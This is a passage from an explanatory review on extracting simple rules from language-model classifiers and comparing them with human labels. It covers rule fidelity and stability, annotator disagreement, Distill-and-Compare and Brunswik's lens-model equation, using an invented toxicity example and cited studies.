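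Averaged over the six tasks, the score moved as predicted after about 61% of the targeted deletions and 48% of the random ones. The gap was largest for toxicity, at 59% against 38%. The words the rule points to matter more to the model than random words, but the rule got even the direction wrong in almost four out of ten cases. The test also required only a change in the score, which is easier to produce than a change in the label. Deleting a word usually affects several variables and can leave a broken sentence, so Gao and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of any single variable.

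### Refitting the rule on other samples

A good explanation should change little if a researcher repeats the whole procedure with another sample of comments. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, tested this with a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. They extracted a small tree from the same forest 100 times, generating new inputs for the forest to label each time. The extracted trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of inputs, and generating more inputs hardly changed this. But the trees often tested different conditions in a different order. All 100 had the same structure only when the procedure could generate up to a million inputs for each split.

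The instability arises when two features separate the model's labels almost equally well. In the 400 comments, insults separate the labels so much better than group names do that almost any sample would lead to the same first split. If the researcher had also recorded "sounds angry", and it separated the labels almost as well as insults do, which feature came first would depend on the sample, and every later split would depend on that choice. Zhou and colleagues therefore test at each split whether a new sample might favour another feature, and generate more inputs until this is unlikely. The number of inputs required grows with the inverse square of the difference in how well the two features separate the labels, so halving the difference quadruples the number.

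Even this doesn't always produce the same tree. In a study of 836 people who had answered an 88-item questionnaire about depression, the most common tree appeared in 86 of 100 repetitions, with up to 500,000 generated inputs per split. Generating that many rows of questionnaire answers is easy, but writing that many realistic comments and paying a language model to label them is expensive. A practical substitute is to draw many random samples, with repeats, from the comments already labelled, fit a rule to each sample, and count how often each feature appears in the rules. A clause about group names that appears in 95 of 100 rules deserves more trust than one that appears in 40. However, the count covers only features that someone recorded.

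Zhou and colleagues note that the instability matters less if the tree replaces the classifier, because the tree then determines each new decision. But if the tree is meant to explain the original classifier, a reason that changes with the sample is probably not why the classifier made its decision.

### Several rules with the same fidelity

Even if an extracted rule is stable, different rules may match the model about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's term for models that predict about equally well but work differently. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all the models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. For extracted rules, the corresponding set would be all the rules whose fidelity is within, say, one percentage point of the highest. According to the survey *Interpretable and Explainable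 Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), equally accurate simplified models can give conflicting explanations of the same system.

Two rules that explain the same label can differ in whether they look biased. In *ReasonX* (2026), two decision trees give the same person the same label, an income above $50,000. The first tree learned from the data, and the second imitates a more complex model with a fidelity of 92.1%. Both use capital gains, but the first also uses the person's age and the second uses education. The trees describe different classifiers, so both may be right. If two rules extracted from one classifier differed in this way, it would be unclear whether the classifier discriminates by age.

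In J-Miner, Gao and colleagues used one set of source models, replaced the Jacobian lens with two other ways of reading the internal states, and extracted new scorecards for four of the tasks. Average fidelity was 89.9% with the Jacobian lens, 90.8% with a simpler lens, and 91.7% with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break internal states into separate features. With the Jacobian lens, 63 of the 64 variables were complete English words. With the simpler lens, 24 were, and the rest were word fragments such as "pekt" or pieces of other scripts. The autoencoder's features had no names. The Jacobian lens had the lowest average fidelity, so the clarity of its scorecards is no evidence that they are closer to how the model works, even though readers will find variables such as "bad" and "worse" the most convincing.

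Researchers can often decide between rival rules by testing the model on inputs where the rules disagree. Suppose that 30 of the 40 flagged comments in the third row sound angry, that 30 quote a slur, and that none of the 60 passed comments does either. Adding "or names a group in an angry tone" to the insult rule gives a fidelity of 94%, and so does adding "or names a group and quotes a slur". The researcher can then write angry comments without a slur and calm comments that quote one, and see which the model flags. If it flags only those that quote a slur, a platform that wants to stop flagging people who report abuse would need to change how the model treats quotations, not anger.

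If two rules give the same label to every possible input, no such test can tell them apart, and choosing between them is Hoffman's problem of the two minerals with one formula. More often, the rules differ on inputs that nobody has tested. A researcher who publishes only one rule should therefore report which other features gave nearly the same fidelity, particularly when a rival rule mentions a social group. A model's owner could also deliberately pick, from among such rules, one that hides a bias, as a later section discusses.

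## What the human labels measure and how firm a standard they are

In the invented example, the model flags 30 comments that human labelers pass. These comments name a group but don't insult anyone. The tests so far can help show which rule the model followed on them, but whether the model made a mistake depends on what the human labels measure.

### Perceptions, definitions and outcomes

A perception label records how a text strikes a reader who has no detailed written definition to apply. A codebook label records a reader's judgment based on such a definition, for instance a platform's policy on hate speech. Some tasks also have an external outcome, a fact that doesn't depend on how anyone reads the text, such as whether a laboratory test shows that the writer has an illness.

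| Standard | Example | What the model gets wrong if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Perception label | Most readers find a comment hostile | How these readers react |
| Codebook label | A comment meets the policy's definition | How the definition applies |
| External outcome | A test confirms that the writer is ill | The fact itself |

Perception labels record how particular readers reacted, and a model's classifications might match other readers' reactions instead, so a researcher has to state whose reactions the model should match. The labels also leave out the readers' reasons. Asking readers for their reasons may not help, because people can misreport the cues they used, as in a dementia study discussed later.

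A model that disagrees with a codebook label can more firmly be called wrong, as long as the codebook's definition settles the case. If a policy covers only insults, a model that follows it shouldn't flag the 30 comments, however many readers dislike them. If the policy covers "hostility" without defining it, coders have to rely on their impressions, so their labels are perception labels in practice.

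An external outcome can show that the model and people are both wrong. Goldberg's psychologists often misjudged the patients' diagnoses, so a model that copied one psychologist perfectly would have copied many mistakes. But the text may contain no sign of the outcome, and then no rule could have predicted it from the text. Many diagnoses are also a doctor's judgement, so they are independent of the people who labelled the texts but still depend on human judgement.

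### How a vote becomes a label

Researchers often ask several people to label each text and keep the majority's answer. If six out of ten people call a comment toxic, the majority label is "toxic", just as it would be if all ten had. If 60% of all readers would call the comment toxic, a second panel of ten would have a 63% chance of giving the same majority label, a 20% chance of a tie and a 17% chance of giving the opposite label.

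On 100 comments with such a vote, a reader picked at random for each comment would disagree with the majority label about 40 times. A model that labelled the comments as randomly picked readers do would also be marked wrong on about 40, although its labels would vary no more than people's do.

This could explain the whole gap in the invented example. Of the 100 comments that name a group without an insult, people label 90 as not toxic. Suppose these labels are majority votes, and that on 75 of the 90 comments the vote was four for "toxic" and six against. Randomly picked readers would flag about 30 of the 75, as many as the model flags. If all 90 votes had been unanimous, no reader would have flagged any of the 90, including the 30 that the model flags. The majority labels and the model's agreement with them (89.75%) are the same in both cases.

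Close votes are common when the task is subjective. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes GoEmotions, a set of 58,011 Reddit comments. Three to five people labelled each comment with one or more of 28 categories. Everyone who labelled a comment chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments, and no two people shared a label for 6.3%.

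A researcher can have an expert decide disputed cases instead of counting votes. This suits codebook labels, because one person can know a definition better than another. It is harder to justify for perception labels, because the expert's impression replaces those of the readers the labels should represent. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical alternative that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Their method estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together, giving reliable annotators more weight. It still assumes that a true label exists, and a reader with an unusual but consistent view may look unreliable.

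The researcher can also keep the whole distribution of labels and record that 60% of readers found the comment toxic. A model can then estimate this share, and its error is the difference between its estimate and 60%. A model that gives "toxic" a probability of 100% matches the majority label but has an error of 40 percentage points.

### Agreement among people as a reference point

If two careful people agree on 80% of the texts, there is little reason to expect a model to agree with either of them on 95%. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) therefore used agreement among people as the standard. They took one yes-or-no classification from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and three human coders labelled the texts using the same codebooks.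 The coders didn't discuss difficult cases. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, adjusts for chance agreement.

Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. Texts that divided the coders also divided the models. Clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among people and between people and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and coding rules, and that researchers shouldn't automatically treat a human label as correct when a model's label differs.

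The three coders were the researchers themselves, all doctoral students at Harvard, so they may read texts more alike than most people would. GPT-5.5 helped write the codebooks, which could favour the models, but the main findings held when the researchers used the original codebooks from three studies.

*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) shows that ambiguity doesn't explain every failure. People looked for six features of rituals, such as singing in unison, and agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.573, while pairs of models reached only 0.233. On singing in unison, the human kappa was 0.92, so there was little ambiguity, but the models' average F1 score was still only 0.57.

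A model that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other also doesn't necessarily read texts as they do. On comments that split readers 60 to 40, two readers picked at random agree only 52% of the time, as would two runs of a model that gave each answer at random in those proportions. A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random reader 60% of the time, which is above the human rate, even though it never gives the minority's answer.

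It helps to compare the model with single annotators as well as with the majority label. The majority is more consistent than its members because their individual mistakes partly cancel out. Measuring the model against it without also measuring each annotator holds the model to a standard that no single person meets. Comparisons with single annotators can also show whether the model regularly agrees more often with one kind of reader. The majority label is still useful because any one person's labels contain mistakes.

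*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compares models with each of three annotators and sorts the mismatches by type. In the most common type for most models, the annotator chose a side and the model answered that it was hard to say. A plain agreement score counts this the same as opposite answers, which would be a more serious difference.

Whether a model is compared with single annotators or with their majority label can also change a conclusion about its confidence. Reiter and colleagues asked models to give a confidence for each label they assigned for offensive language. Stated confidence differed from the rate of agreement with human labels by an average of 22 percentage points when the labels came from single annotators, and by 16 points when they came from the majority.

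People and models should also label text under the same conditions. Reiter and colleagues reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of their 3,000 tweets, collected with five versions of the task. Judging offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share that people labelled offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but raised the models' share by 2.7 points. Part of an apparent gap between a model and people may therefore come from differences in how each received the question.

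### When the codebook leaves something out

A clear definition improves agreement, but coders can agree on labels that are wrong for the researcher's purpose. Halterman and Keith show this in *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), a study of how political scientists classify news reports. They limit their argument to tasks in which a complete codebook would settle every case. They distinguish operationalisation errors, which are failures to apply the codebook correctly, from conceptualisation errors, which are gaps in the codebook.

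Codebooks differ in how they define a protest. ACLED, a widely used dataset, requires at least three participants and excludes events where the protesters are violent. Another dataset, ACE, counts riots and requires "a large number of people". A report of angry young people smashing shop windows could therefore be a protest under ACE but not under ACLED, even if both sets of coders applied their codebooks correctly.

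Halterman and Keith simulated a researcher who wants to know how peaceful protests affect an election. In their artificial data, a peaceful protest raises the outcome by 1 and a violent event lowers it by 5. They used two codebooks. The complete one excludes violent events. The incomplete one doesn't address violence, and the simulated annotators count violent events as protests. In each of 250 simulations, a model labelled 10,000 documents with some random errors, and 1,000 of these documents also had human labels that followed the codebook exactly. Halterman and Keith then used the human labels to correct for the model's errors with a statistical method called design-based supervised learning (DSL).

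Halterman and Keith report that estimates were unbiased with the complete codebook but always biased with the incomplete one, where a more accurate model only made them more precise. DSL couldn't remove the bias because it treats the human labels as correct.

Their published settings allow a rough calculation of the damage. About 14.4% of the documents describe peaceful protests and 5% describe violent events, so violent events make up 26% of what the incomplete codebook counts as protest. The average effect of a "protest" is then:

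0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × (−5) ≈ −0.5

The researcher would conclude that protests lower the outcome, when peaceful protests raise it. (The same calculation with the complete codebook gives about +1.3, slightly above the true value because violent events now lower the average of the non-protests.) The researcher's conclusion would still have the wrong sign even if the model agreed with the human labels on every document.

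The simulation leaves out one warning that a real project might get. Human coders who meet a riot and find nothing about violence in the codebook would probably ask, or give different answers. Halterman and Keith worry that a language model will instead return a plausible label without signalling any doubt. Comparing several models may restore some of the warning. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 825 utterances that experts had also labelled, and the models' majority label was less accurate where they disagreed more. But models that share a habit will agree on the same wrong label, so people still need to examine the definition. (People's own labelling can improve too, for example after they see contrasting cases, which a later section covers.)

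### Disagreement as noise or as information

One view is that each text has a true label and annotators disagree because some of them make errors. They get tired, misread sentences or lack expertise. Combining their votes is then a sensible way to remove the errors and get a better standard. The opposing view is that people can read the same text differently with equal justification, particularly when judging whether something is offensive. A majority vote then deletes information about who perceives what, and the minority's readings have no effect on how a model is trained or tested.

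Chew and colleagues put both views into one formula. The label that annotator i believes is right for text j is:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the reading that people share and δᵢⱼ is the annotator's lasting departure from it. If every δᵢⱼ is zero, there is one truth and all disagreement is noise. The label the annotator gives also depends on how difficult the text is, the annotator's general habits and passing factors such as tiredness.

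To see which view fits a real task, they used a dataset in which four annotators judged 500 pairs of sentences on whether one sentence follows from the other. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and its written explanation, including their own, made sense. These later judgments should depend mostly on the text if disagreement comes mainly from difficult texts, but more on who is judging and whose label it is if people have different standards.

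| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Who judges the label | 1.16 |
| The text | 0.94 |
| The particular pair of labeller and judge | 0.23 |
| Who gave the label | 0.02 |

The table seems to give only mixed support to Chew and colleagues' conclusion that individual truths describe this task better than a single truth. The text matters almost as much as the judge, and differences between judges may only mean that some are stricter. The variation between pairs is the best evidence for different readings, because it shows that certain people regularly accept or reject each other's reasoning. However, this variation is fairly small and comes from only four people. As the researchers acknowledge, two people may also agree because they share a shortcut.

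The practical difference between the two views of human variation is clearest when no external truth exists. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco asked 26 language models what would be legally reasonable in 25 situations and compared the answers with those of about 250 people. The models were often close to the typical human answer but varied much less. Nearly all the models, for example, gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord. Someone who sees human variation as noise could call this an improvement, while someone who sees it as information would object that a range of views had become a fixed rule. On some questions the typical answers were also far apart. The median answer for how long a government may reasonably detain an immigrant before deportation was 10 days among people and 90 days among models.

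The models' overall pattern of answers was slightly closer to that of white, male, older and more educated people, with differences of at most a quarter of a standard deviation. A researcher who had kept only the average human answer couldn't have found these differences.

### Whether models can predict where people disagree

If disagreement is information, a model should ideally be able to predict which texts will divide people. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* on five datasets, one on hate speech, one on the helpfulness of chatbot answers and three on emotions drawn from GoEmotions. The models had 8 to 671 billion parameters. Some were ordinary chat models, which answered either directly or after reasoning step by step, and others were reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, trained on problems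 with checkable answers, such as mathematics. There were 60 set-ups in all, because the tests also varied whether the prompt included examples and which of two methods was used to obtain a distribution over labels.

Asking a model directly what share of people would say yes gave better estimates of that share than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. The counting method was better at predicting the majority label, so success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other.

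The hardest test used 200 texts per dataset, and on each text between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. The table gives the average error in the estimated share, in percentage points, for prompts without examples. ModernBERT is a much smaller model that the researchers trained on human votes.

| Dataset | Chat models, direct | Chat models, step by step | Reasoning models | ModernBERT |
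|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 27.2 | 20.2 | 24.0 | 9.4 |
| Hate speech | 23.3 | 20.7 | 22.2 | 24.6 |
| Positive emotion | 29.4 | 23.7 | 26.0 | 14.8 |
| Negative emotion | 27.9 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 15.3 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22.3 | 19.3 | 24.6 | 13.8 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the chat models, but the reasoning models did worse than chat models that used it. In 50 matched comparisons on these contested texts, including some with examples in the prompt, reasoning models beat chat models only 18% of the time. Results were mixed on ordinary random samples.

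None of the language models' averages in the table is good. The minority share was always at least a third, so someone who answered "50%" every time would never be off by more than 16.7 points. The models weren't told that the texts were contested, but the test was meant to measure whether they could recognise this.

Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's answer relied on everyone applying the guidelines in the same way, while V3's took people's different backgrounds into account. In effect, R1 treated perception labels as codebook labels. The study tested early reasoning models, and later ones may do better.

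The 2026 study by Inoshita and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models with about eight billion parameters. Each model labelled 2,000 GoEmotions comments 40 times. The spread of its answers had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.24 with the spread of human votes, compared with 0.47 for a small model trained on the dataset. The method partly explains the low correlations, because repeated sampling was also the less effective approach in the study by Ni and colleagues, and random variation in one model's answers is not the same as disagreement between people.

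But the models also did badly on comments where all the annotators agreed, so human disagreement can't be the whole explanation. Their outputs correlated most strongly with human votes for emotions that people usually express with obvious words, such as gratitude (0.59 to 0.76), and most weakly for those that depend on context, such as approval (0.10 to 0.15) and realisation (0.05 to 0.18). This pattern would fit an implicit rule that relies heavily on explicit emotion words, and extracting the rule would test this.

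## Comparing the model's rule with the human one

To compare the model's rule with the one people follow, a researcher fits one rule to the model's labels and another of the same kind to the human labels, using the same texts and features for both. Any difference between the fitted rules then comes from the labels or from chance. If the researcher instead compared a tree for the model with a scorecard for people, some of the differences would come from the form of the rule.

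The features have to suit both the source model's labels and the human labels. If a language model proposes features after seeing only the source model's labels, they will tend to describe what the source model responds to, and the human rule may fit badly for that reason alone. Collecting proposals from both sets of labels is safer.

The form of the rule also affects the comparison. In the invented example, a decision tree fitted to the human labels gives the same insult rule as the tree for the model. The trees' labels therefore don't show that, among comments that name a group without insulting anyone, the model flags four times as many as the human labelers do.

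### Distill-and-Compare

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) applied an early version of this method to black-box risk scores, such as those that courts and lenders use. It assumed that the researcher can't query the scoring system and has only a table of people's features, their scores and what later happened to them. It fitted one model to the scores (the mimic model) and another to the outcomes (the outcome model). To compare a language model with people, one would replace the outcomes with human labels.

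Tan and colleagues avoided trees because it isn't obvious how to compare two of them. They used a kind of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and from pairs of features if needed:

prediction = c₀ + Σ cᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ cᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here cᵢ(xᵢ) is the contribution of feature i when it has the value xᵢ. This is a scorecard in which the points for a feature such as age can follow a curve. Because the contributions add up, the researcher can subtract one model's curve from the other's. At age 19, for instance, the difference is how much more risk the score assigns than the outcomes support.

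The model's outputs and the human labels have to be on matching scales before anyone subtracts one from the other. A Chicago police risk score hardly tracked the real risk below 350 points but rose steeply with it above that. Tan and colleagues therefore rescaled the score first, because otherwise a difference in scale would have looked like a difference in rules. Yes-or-no labels don't have this problem, but a language model's confidence ratings might.

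The method was checked on two scores whose workings were partly known. One was a simple formula for predicting whether a person stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for signs of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic model recovered these points exactly and gave zero to all the other features. The other was the Chicago score, which used only 8 of the 16 features in the data, according to the police. The mimic model gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give them importance, so they carried information about the outcome that the score did not use.

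The best-known case was COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The mimic and outcome models showed similar effects for earlier offences. But COMPAS rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes supported. It also rated 18- and 19-year-olds as low-risk, although they appeared to have the highest risk of any age in the outcome model. Tan and colleagues are cautious about explaining these differences, noting that only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, that COMPAS may have a simpler form than the outcome model, and that the outcomes themselves may reflect discrimination.

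COMPAS may also use features that the data lack, and the researchers tested for this. If a missing feature affects the score and also predicts the outcome, the mimic and outcome models should go wrong on the same people, so their errors should correlate. The 95% confidence interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS, while the correlation was zero or very close to it for the other three scores. More data wouldn't have solved the problem, since adding scores for another 3,000 people reduced the mimic model's typical error only from 2.0 to 1.98 points on a ten-point scale.

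The test can't detect a missing feature that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome, because omitting it would increase only the mimic model's errors. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for hidden bias. If a language model reacts to dialect and people don't, and nobody has recorded dialect, the two fitted models' errors may not correlate.

### The lens-model equation

Psychologists were comparing pairs of fitted rules long before this, using Brunswik's lens model. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* sets out the usual version, in which one weighted sum of the cues predicts the facts and another predicts the person's judgements. In 1964, Tucker gave an equation that relates the two sums to the judge's overall success:

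r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Here the source model is the judge, and the human labels take the place of the facts. The definitions in the table are adapted from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013).

| Term | Correlation between | In the 400 comments |
|---|---|---|
| r | the model's labels and the human labels | 0.81 |
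| Rₛ | the model's labels and the weighted sum fitted to them | 0.77 |
| Rₑ | the human labels and the weighted sum fitted to them | 0.83 |
| G | the two weighted sums | 0.98 |
| C | what the two weighted sums leave unexplained (their errors) | 0.51 |

The equation holds because each label is a prediction plus an error. In ordinary linear regression, the errors don't correlate with any weighted sum of the same features. The correlation between the two sets of labels therefore has only two parts, one from the predictions and one from the errors.

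As before, a toxic label counts as 1 and any other label as 0. Because the set is balanced, a feature's weight is the share of examples labeled toxic when the feature is present minus the share labeled toxic when it is absent. For insults, the model's weight is 0.94 − 0.21 = 0.73.

| Feature | Weight for the model | Weight for people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an insult | 0.73 | 0.825 | −0.095 |
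| Names a social group | 0.23 | 0.075 | +0.155 |

Putting the values into the equation gives:

r = 0.98 × 0.83 × 0.77 + 0.51 × 0.35 ≈ 0.63 + 0.18 = 0.81

The group name counts three times as much for the model as it does for people, even though the summary figures all look good. The model and people agree on 359 of the 400 comments, kappa is 0.80, and G is 0.98, which seems to show that they follow nearly the same rule.

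G doesn't reflect this because it compares the weighted sums as a whole, and both sums depend mostly on insults. If G rose to 1 and the other terms stayed the same, r would rise only from 0.81 to 0.82. A researcher looking for bias can't ignore even so small a loss, though it would be reasonable to ignore it when only checking whether the model is good enough on average.

Rₛ falls if the judge is inconsistent, relies on something nobody recorded, or combines the features in a way that a sum can't express. Psychologists often call it consistency, but the model in the example would have an Rₛ of 0.77 even if it gave the same 400 labels on every run.

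The C of 0.51 is unusually high. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average of 0.08 from earlier research, although most of those studies compared judgements with later events, not two readers of the same text. Within each row of the example, the model flags nearly every comment that people flag, so both must be responding to something besides insults and group names, perhaps threats. Like the correlated errors for COMPAS, a high C is a reason to record more features.

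The equation is exact only for linear regression. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* (Yang, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) used logistic regression for nurses' yes-or-no judgements. The errors of one fit can then correlate with the predictions of the other, so the equation needed two extra terms. The study also had only 20 different patients, whose vital signs tended to worsen together. This made the weights so uncertain that the researchers left out one of the five signs.

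Logistic scorecards lead to the same conclusion. A group name multiplies the odds of a toxic label by about 18 for the model but only by about 2.7 for people.

### The lens model applied to language models

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, used this approach to compare language models with a court and a bank. They fitted a logistic regression to the institution's past decisions, fitted another to a model's decisions on the same cases, and calculated the cosine between the two lists of weights:

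cos θ = (β₁ · β₂) / (‖β₁‖ ‖β₂‖)

The cosine is 1 if the weights have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. In the 400 comments, where the two features are independent and equally common, the cosine of the linear weights equals G.

The 1,000 cases came from the European Court of Human Rights and concerned the right to a fair trial. Each was described by 45 yes-or-no features. Cosines for ten models ranged from −0.21 (GPT-5.4-nano) to 0.84 (GPT-5.4-mini). Models with higher cosines tended to reach the court's decision more often (a correlation of 0.85 across models and prompts).

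The bank's decisions came from a German consumer credit dataset. On it, five models had cosines between −0.25 and 0.06, and they matched the bank on only 44% to 54% of a balanced set of cases. But their decisions were consistent enough that a regression on the applicants' details could rank a model's approvals above its refusals in more than 90% of pairs. In lens model terms, Rₛ was high and G was close to zero, so the models followed their own rules, which were largely unrelated to the bank's.

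A cosine doesn't measure how readily a model gives a positive label. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of the applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68%, yet their cosines with the bank's rule were almost the same (0.03 and −0.03). A cosine close to 1 can also hide a large difference in one weight, as happened with the 400 comments. Weller and Barkett therefore also compared the weights of particular features, such as the applicant's sex.

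With dozens of features, errors in the estimated weights also pull the cosine towards zero. A researcher can estimate the size of this effect by splitting the human labels at random into two halves, fitting a rule to each half and calculating the cosine between the two rules. If that cosine is only 0.85, then a cosine of 0.84 between the model's rule and the human one is about as close a match as the data can show.

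### Finding where the rules differ

In the invented example, the summary figures hide differences between the model's rule and the human one. These differences appear in the separate weights, in the share of items flagged for each combination of features, and in a rule that predicts where the two sets of labels differ. Each of these three comparisons needs a measure of uncertainty.

The group weight is 0.155 higher for the model than for people. If the two fits came from separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for this difference would run from 0.07 to 0.24. But the model and people labelled the same comments, and a comment that is unusually hostile tends to push both labels the same way. This shared variation cancels out when one subtracts the weights. Tan and colleagues allow for it with a covariance term:

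Var(wₛ − wₑ) = Var(wₛ) + Var(wₑ) − 2 Cov(wₛ, wₑ)

Here wₛ is the model's weight and wₑ is the weight for people. The interval then narrows to between 0.10 and 0.21. For measures without a simple formula, such as G, the researcher can again refit the rules to random samples drawn with replacement, keeping each comment's two labels together, and see how much the result varies. If several comments come from one template or one author, each sample should include all of them or none.

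The model and people disagree mainly about comments that name a group but insult nobody, which account for 30 of the 41 disagreements. The model flags 30 percentage points more of these comments than people do, with an interval from 21 to 39 points. For the other three kinds of comment, the difference is at most 5 points and could be due to chance. The ordinary sample has only ten comments that name a group but insult nobody. The model would flag four of them and people one, but three disagreements would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

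With 20 features there are about a million possible combinations, so a researcher can't check every row, but can instead fit a rule that predicts whether the model and people will disagree. In the example, the rule "names a group and contains no insult" picks out 100 comments with a disagreement rate of 30%, compared with 3.7% for the rest. Like any extracted rule, this one needs to be tested on new comments.

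The researcher should fit this rule to all the comments, including those where the labels agree. In *Dementia Through Different Eyes* (Peled-Cohen, Zadok and colleagues, 2025), people and language models judged from transcripts whether a speaker had dementia. Peled-Cohen and colleagues, however, fitted a separate regression to only the 121 transcripts on which people disagreed with both the models and the clinical diagnosis. Over all 514 transcripts, people tended to take vague language as a sign of dementia. In the 121, it seemed to count as a sign of health, and the researchers concluded that people use this cue inconsistently.

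Selecting only disagreements could by itself reverse the sign. Every human label in those 121 cases is by definition the opposite of the diagnosis, so any cue that the diagnosis follows closely will appear to push people the other way. The same happens among the 41 disagreement cases in the invented example, where people flag none of the 8 comments that contain an insult and 3 of the 33 that don't. Someone who looked only at these cases would conclude that people treat insults as a sign that a comment is harmless.

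A language model can also describe the disagreements in words, which helps when no recorded feature explains them. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) grouped texts by meaning and picked the groups in which a classifier made more errors than usual. One language model described what the texts in a group had in common, and another checked the description against texts inside and outside the group. The first model then revised the description until it fitted more than 80% of the texts inside and less than 20% of those outside, with a limit of five revisions.

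The classifiers were small, older models, judged against each dataset's own labels. The check also tests only whether a description fits the group, not whether it explains the errors. "Comments about religion" might describe a group perfectly even if the model errs only on the sarcastic ones. To test the explanation, a researcher should find new texts that fit the description and see whether the model and people differ more often on those than on other texts.

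### Four kinds of difference

Two rules can give different labels for quite different reasons, and each would call for a different remedy.

| Difference | Sign in the fitted rules | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Another feature | A weight near zero for one side only | Edit the feature and collect both labels again |
| Another weight | Both weights clearly above or below zero, but in different proportions | Compare matched pairs that differ in that feature |
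| Another threshold | Similar weights, but one side says yes more often everywhere | Compare how each side ranks the texts |
| Less consistency | All the weights smaller in the same proportion | Have the same texts labelled again |

The Chicago police score leaves out eight features that carry information about the outcomes. In the invented example, the model and people seem to differ more in how much weight they give group names than in whether they use them. The human weight is small, at 0.075, but its interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.13, so group names probably have some effect on people's labels too.

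A model can detect a feature even when the feature's weight is near zero. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied the lens model to language models that judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. He split the language model's side of the lens into what its internal states represent and how its answer uses them. Simple classifiers trained on the internal states separated the human and AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not. Researchers who can read a model's internal states can use this approach to tell whether a feature is missing from the model or only from its decision.

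A threshold is the amount of evidence a judge requires before saying yes. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates it from sensitivity, the ability to tell the classes apart. Laubrock describes a pilot test in which four commercial models judged whether chat messages were written by students or by AI. None of them labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. But when AI messages were paired with student messages and compared by confidence rating, Claude Opus 4.6 had rated the AI message as more AI-like in 69% to 90% of pairs, depending on the prompt, so a lower threshold would have caught many more AI messages. For GPT-5.4-mini the figure was 20% to 34%. Changing its threshold would not fix this, because it tended to rate the students' messages as more AI-like than the AI's.

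In the invented example, the model flags 230 comments and people flag 195, but a lower threshold can't be the main difference between them. It would raise the flagging rate in every row, whereas the model is more lenient than people where a comment contains neither feature and much stricter where a comment only names a group. If people lowered their threshold until they flagged 230 comments, and the log-odds moved by the same amount in each row, they would flag about 98, 94, 24 and 13 comments in the four rows. The model flags 98, 90, 40 and 2.

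Random mistakes can't explain the pattern either. If the model followed the human rule but reversed some labels at random, every linear weight would shrink by the same factor. The model's insult weight is 0.885 times the human one, so its group weight should have fallen from 0.075 to about 0.07, but it is 0.23.

According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), weighted sums usually fit human judgements well, but people apply their weights unevenly, and language models are often more consistent. The dementia study seems to be an extreme case. With the same 38 features, McFadden's R², a measure of fit from 0 to 1, was 0.527 for the language models' judgements and 0.058 for people's. Agreement among the people was also low (kappa = 0.28).

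But a poor fit could also mean that people respond to something outside the 38 features. The comparison may also favour the language models, because GPT-4o marked the features and was one of the three models whose votes the regression predicted. One test would be to split the ten people who judged each transcript into two groups of five. If the groups' majority votes agreed well, people would be following a common rule that the features miss.

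Noise in the features can also look like a difference between rules. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) studied when people and twelve language models accept general statements about a category. It considered how common the property is in the category and how strongly the property points to that category. For people, the second factor matters most when the property is rare. The smaller models didn't clearly show this pattern when the researchers used each model's own ratings of the two factors. With human ratings, or ratings averaged over several models, all twelve showed a trend in the same direction as people, though not always a significant one. The smaller models' judgements may have followed the human pattern, with their ratings of the factors too noisy to reveal it.

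## What comparisons with human judgement have found

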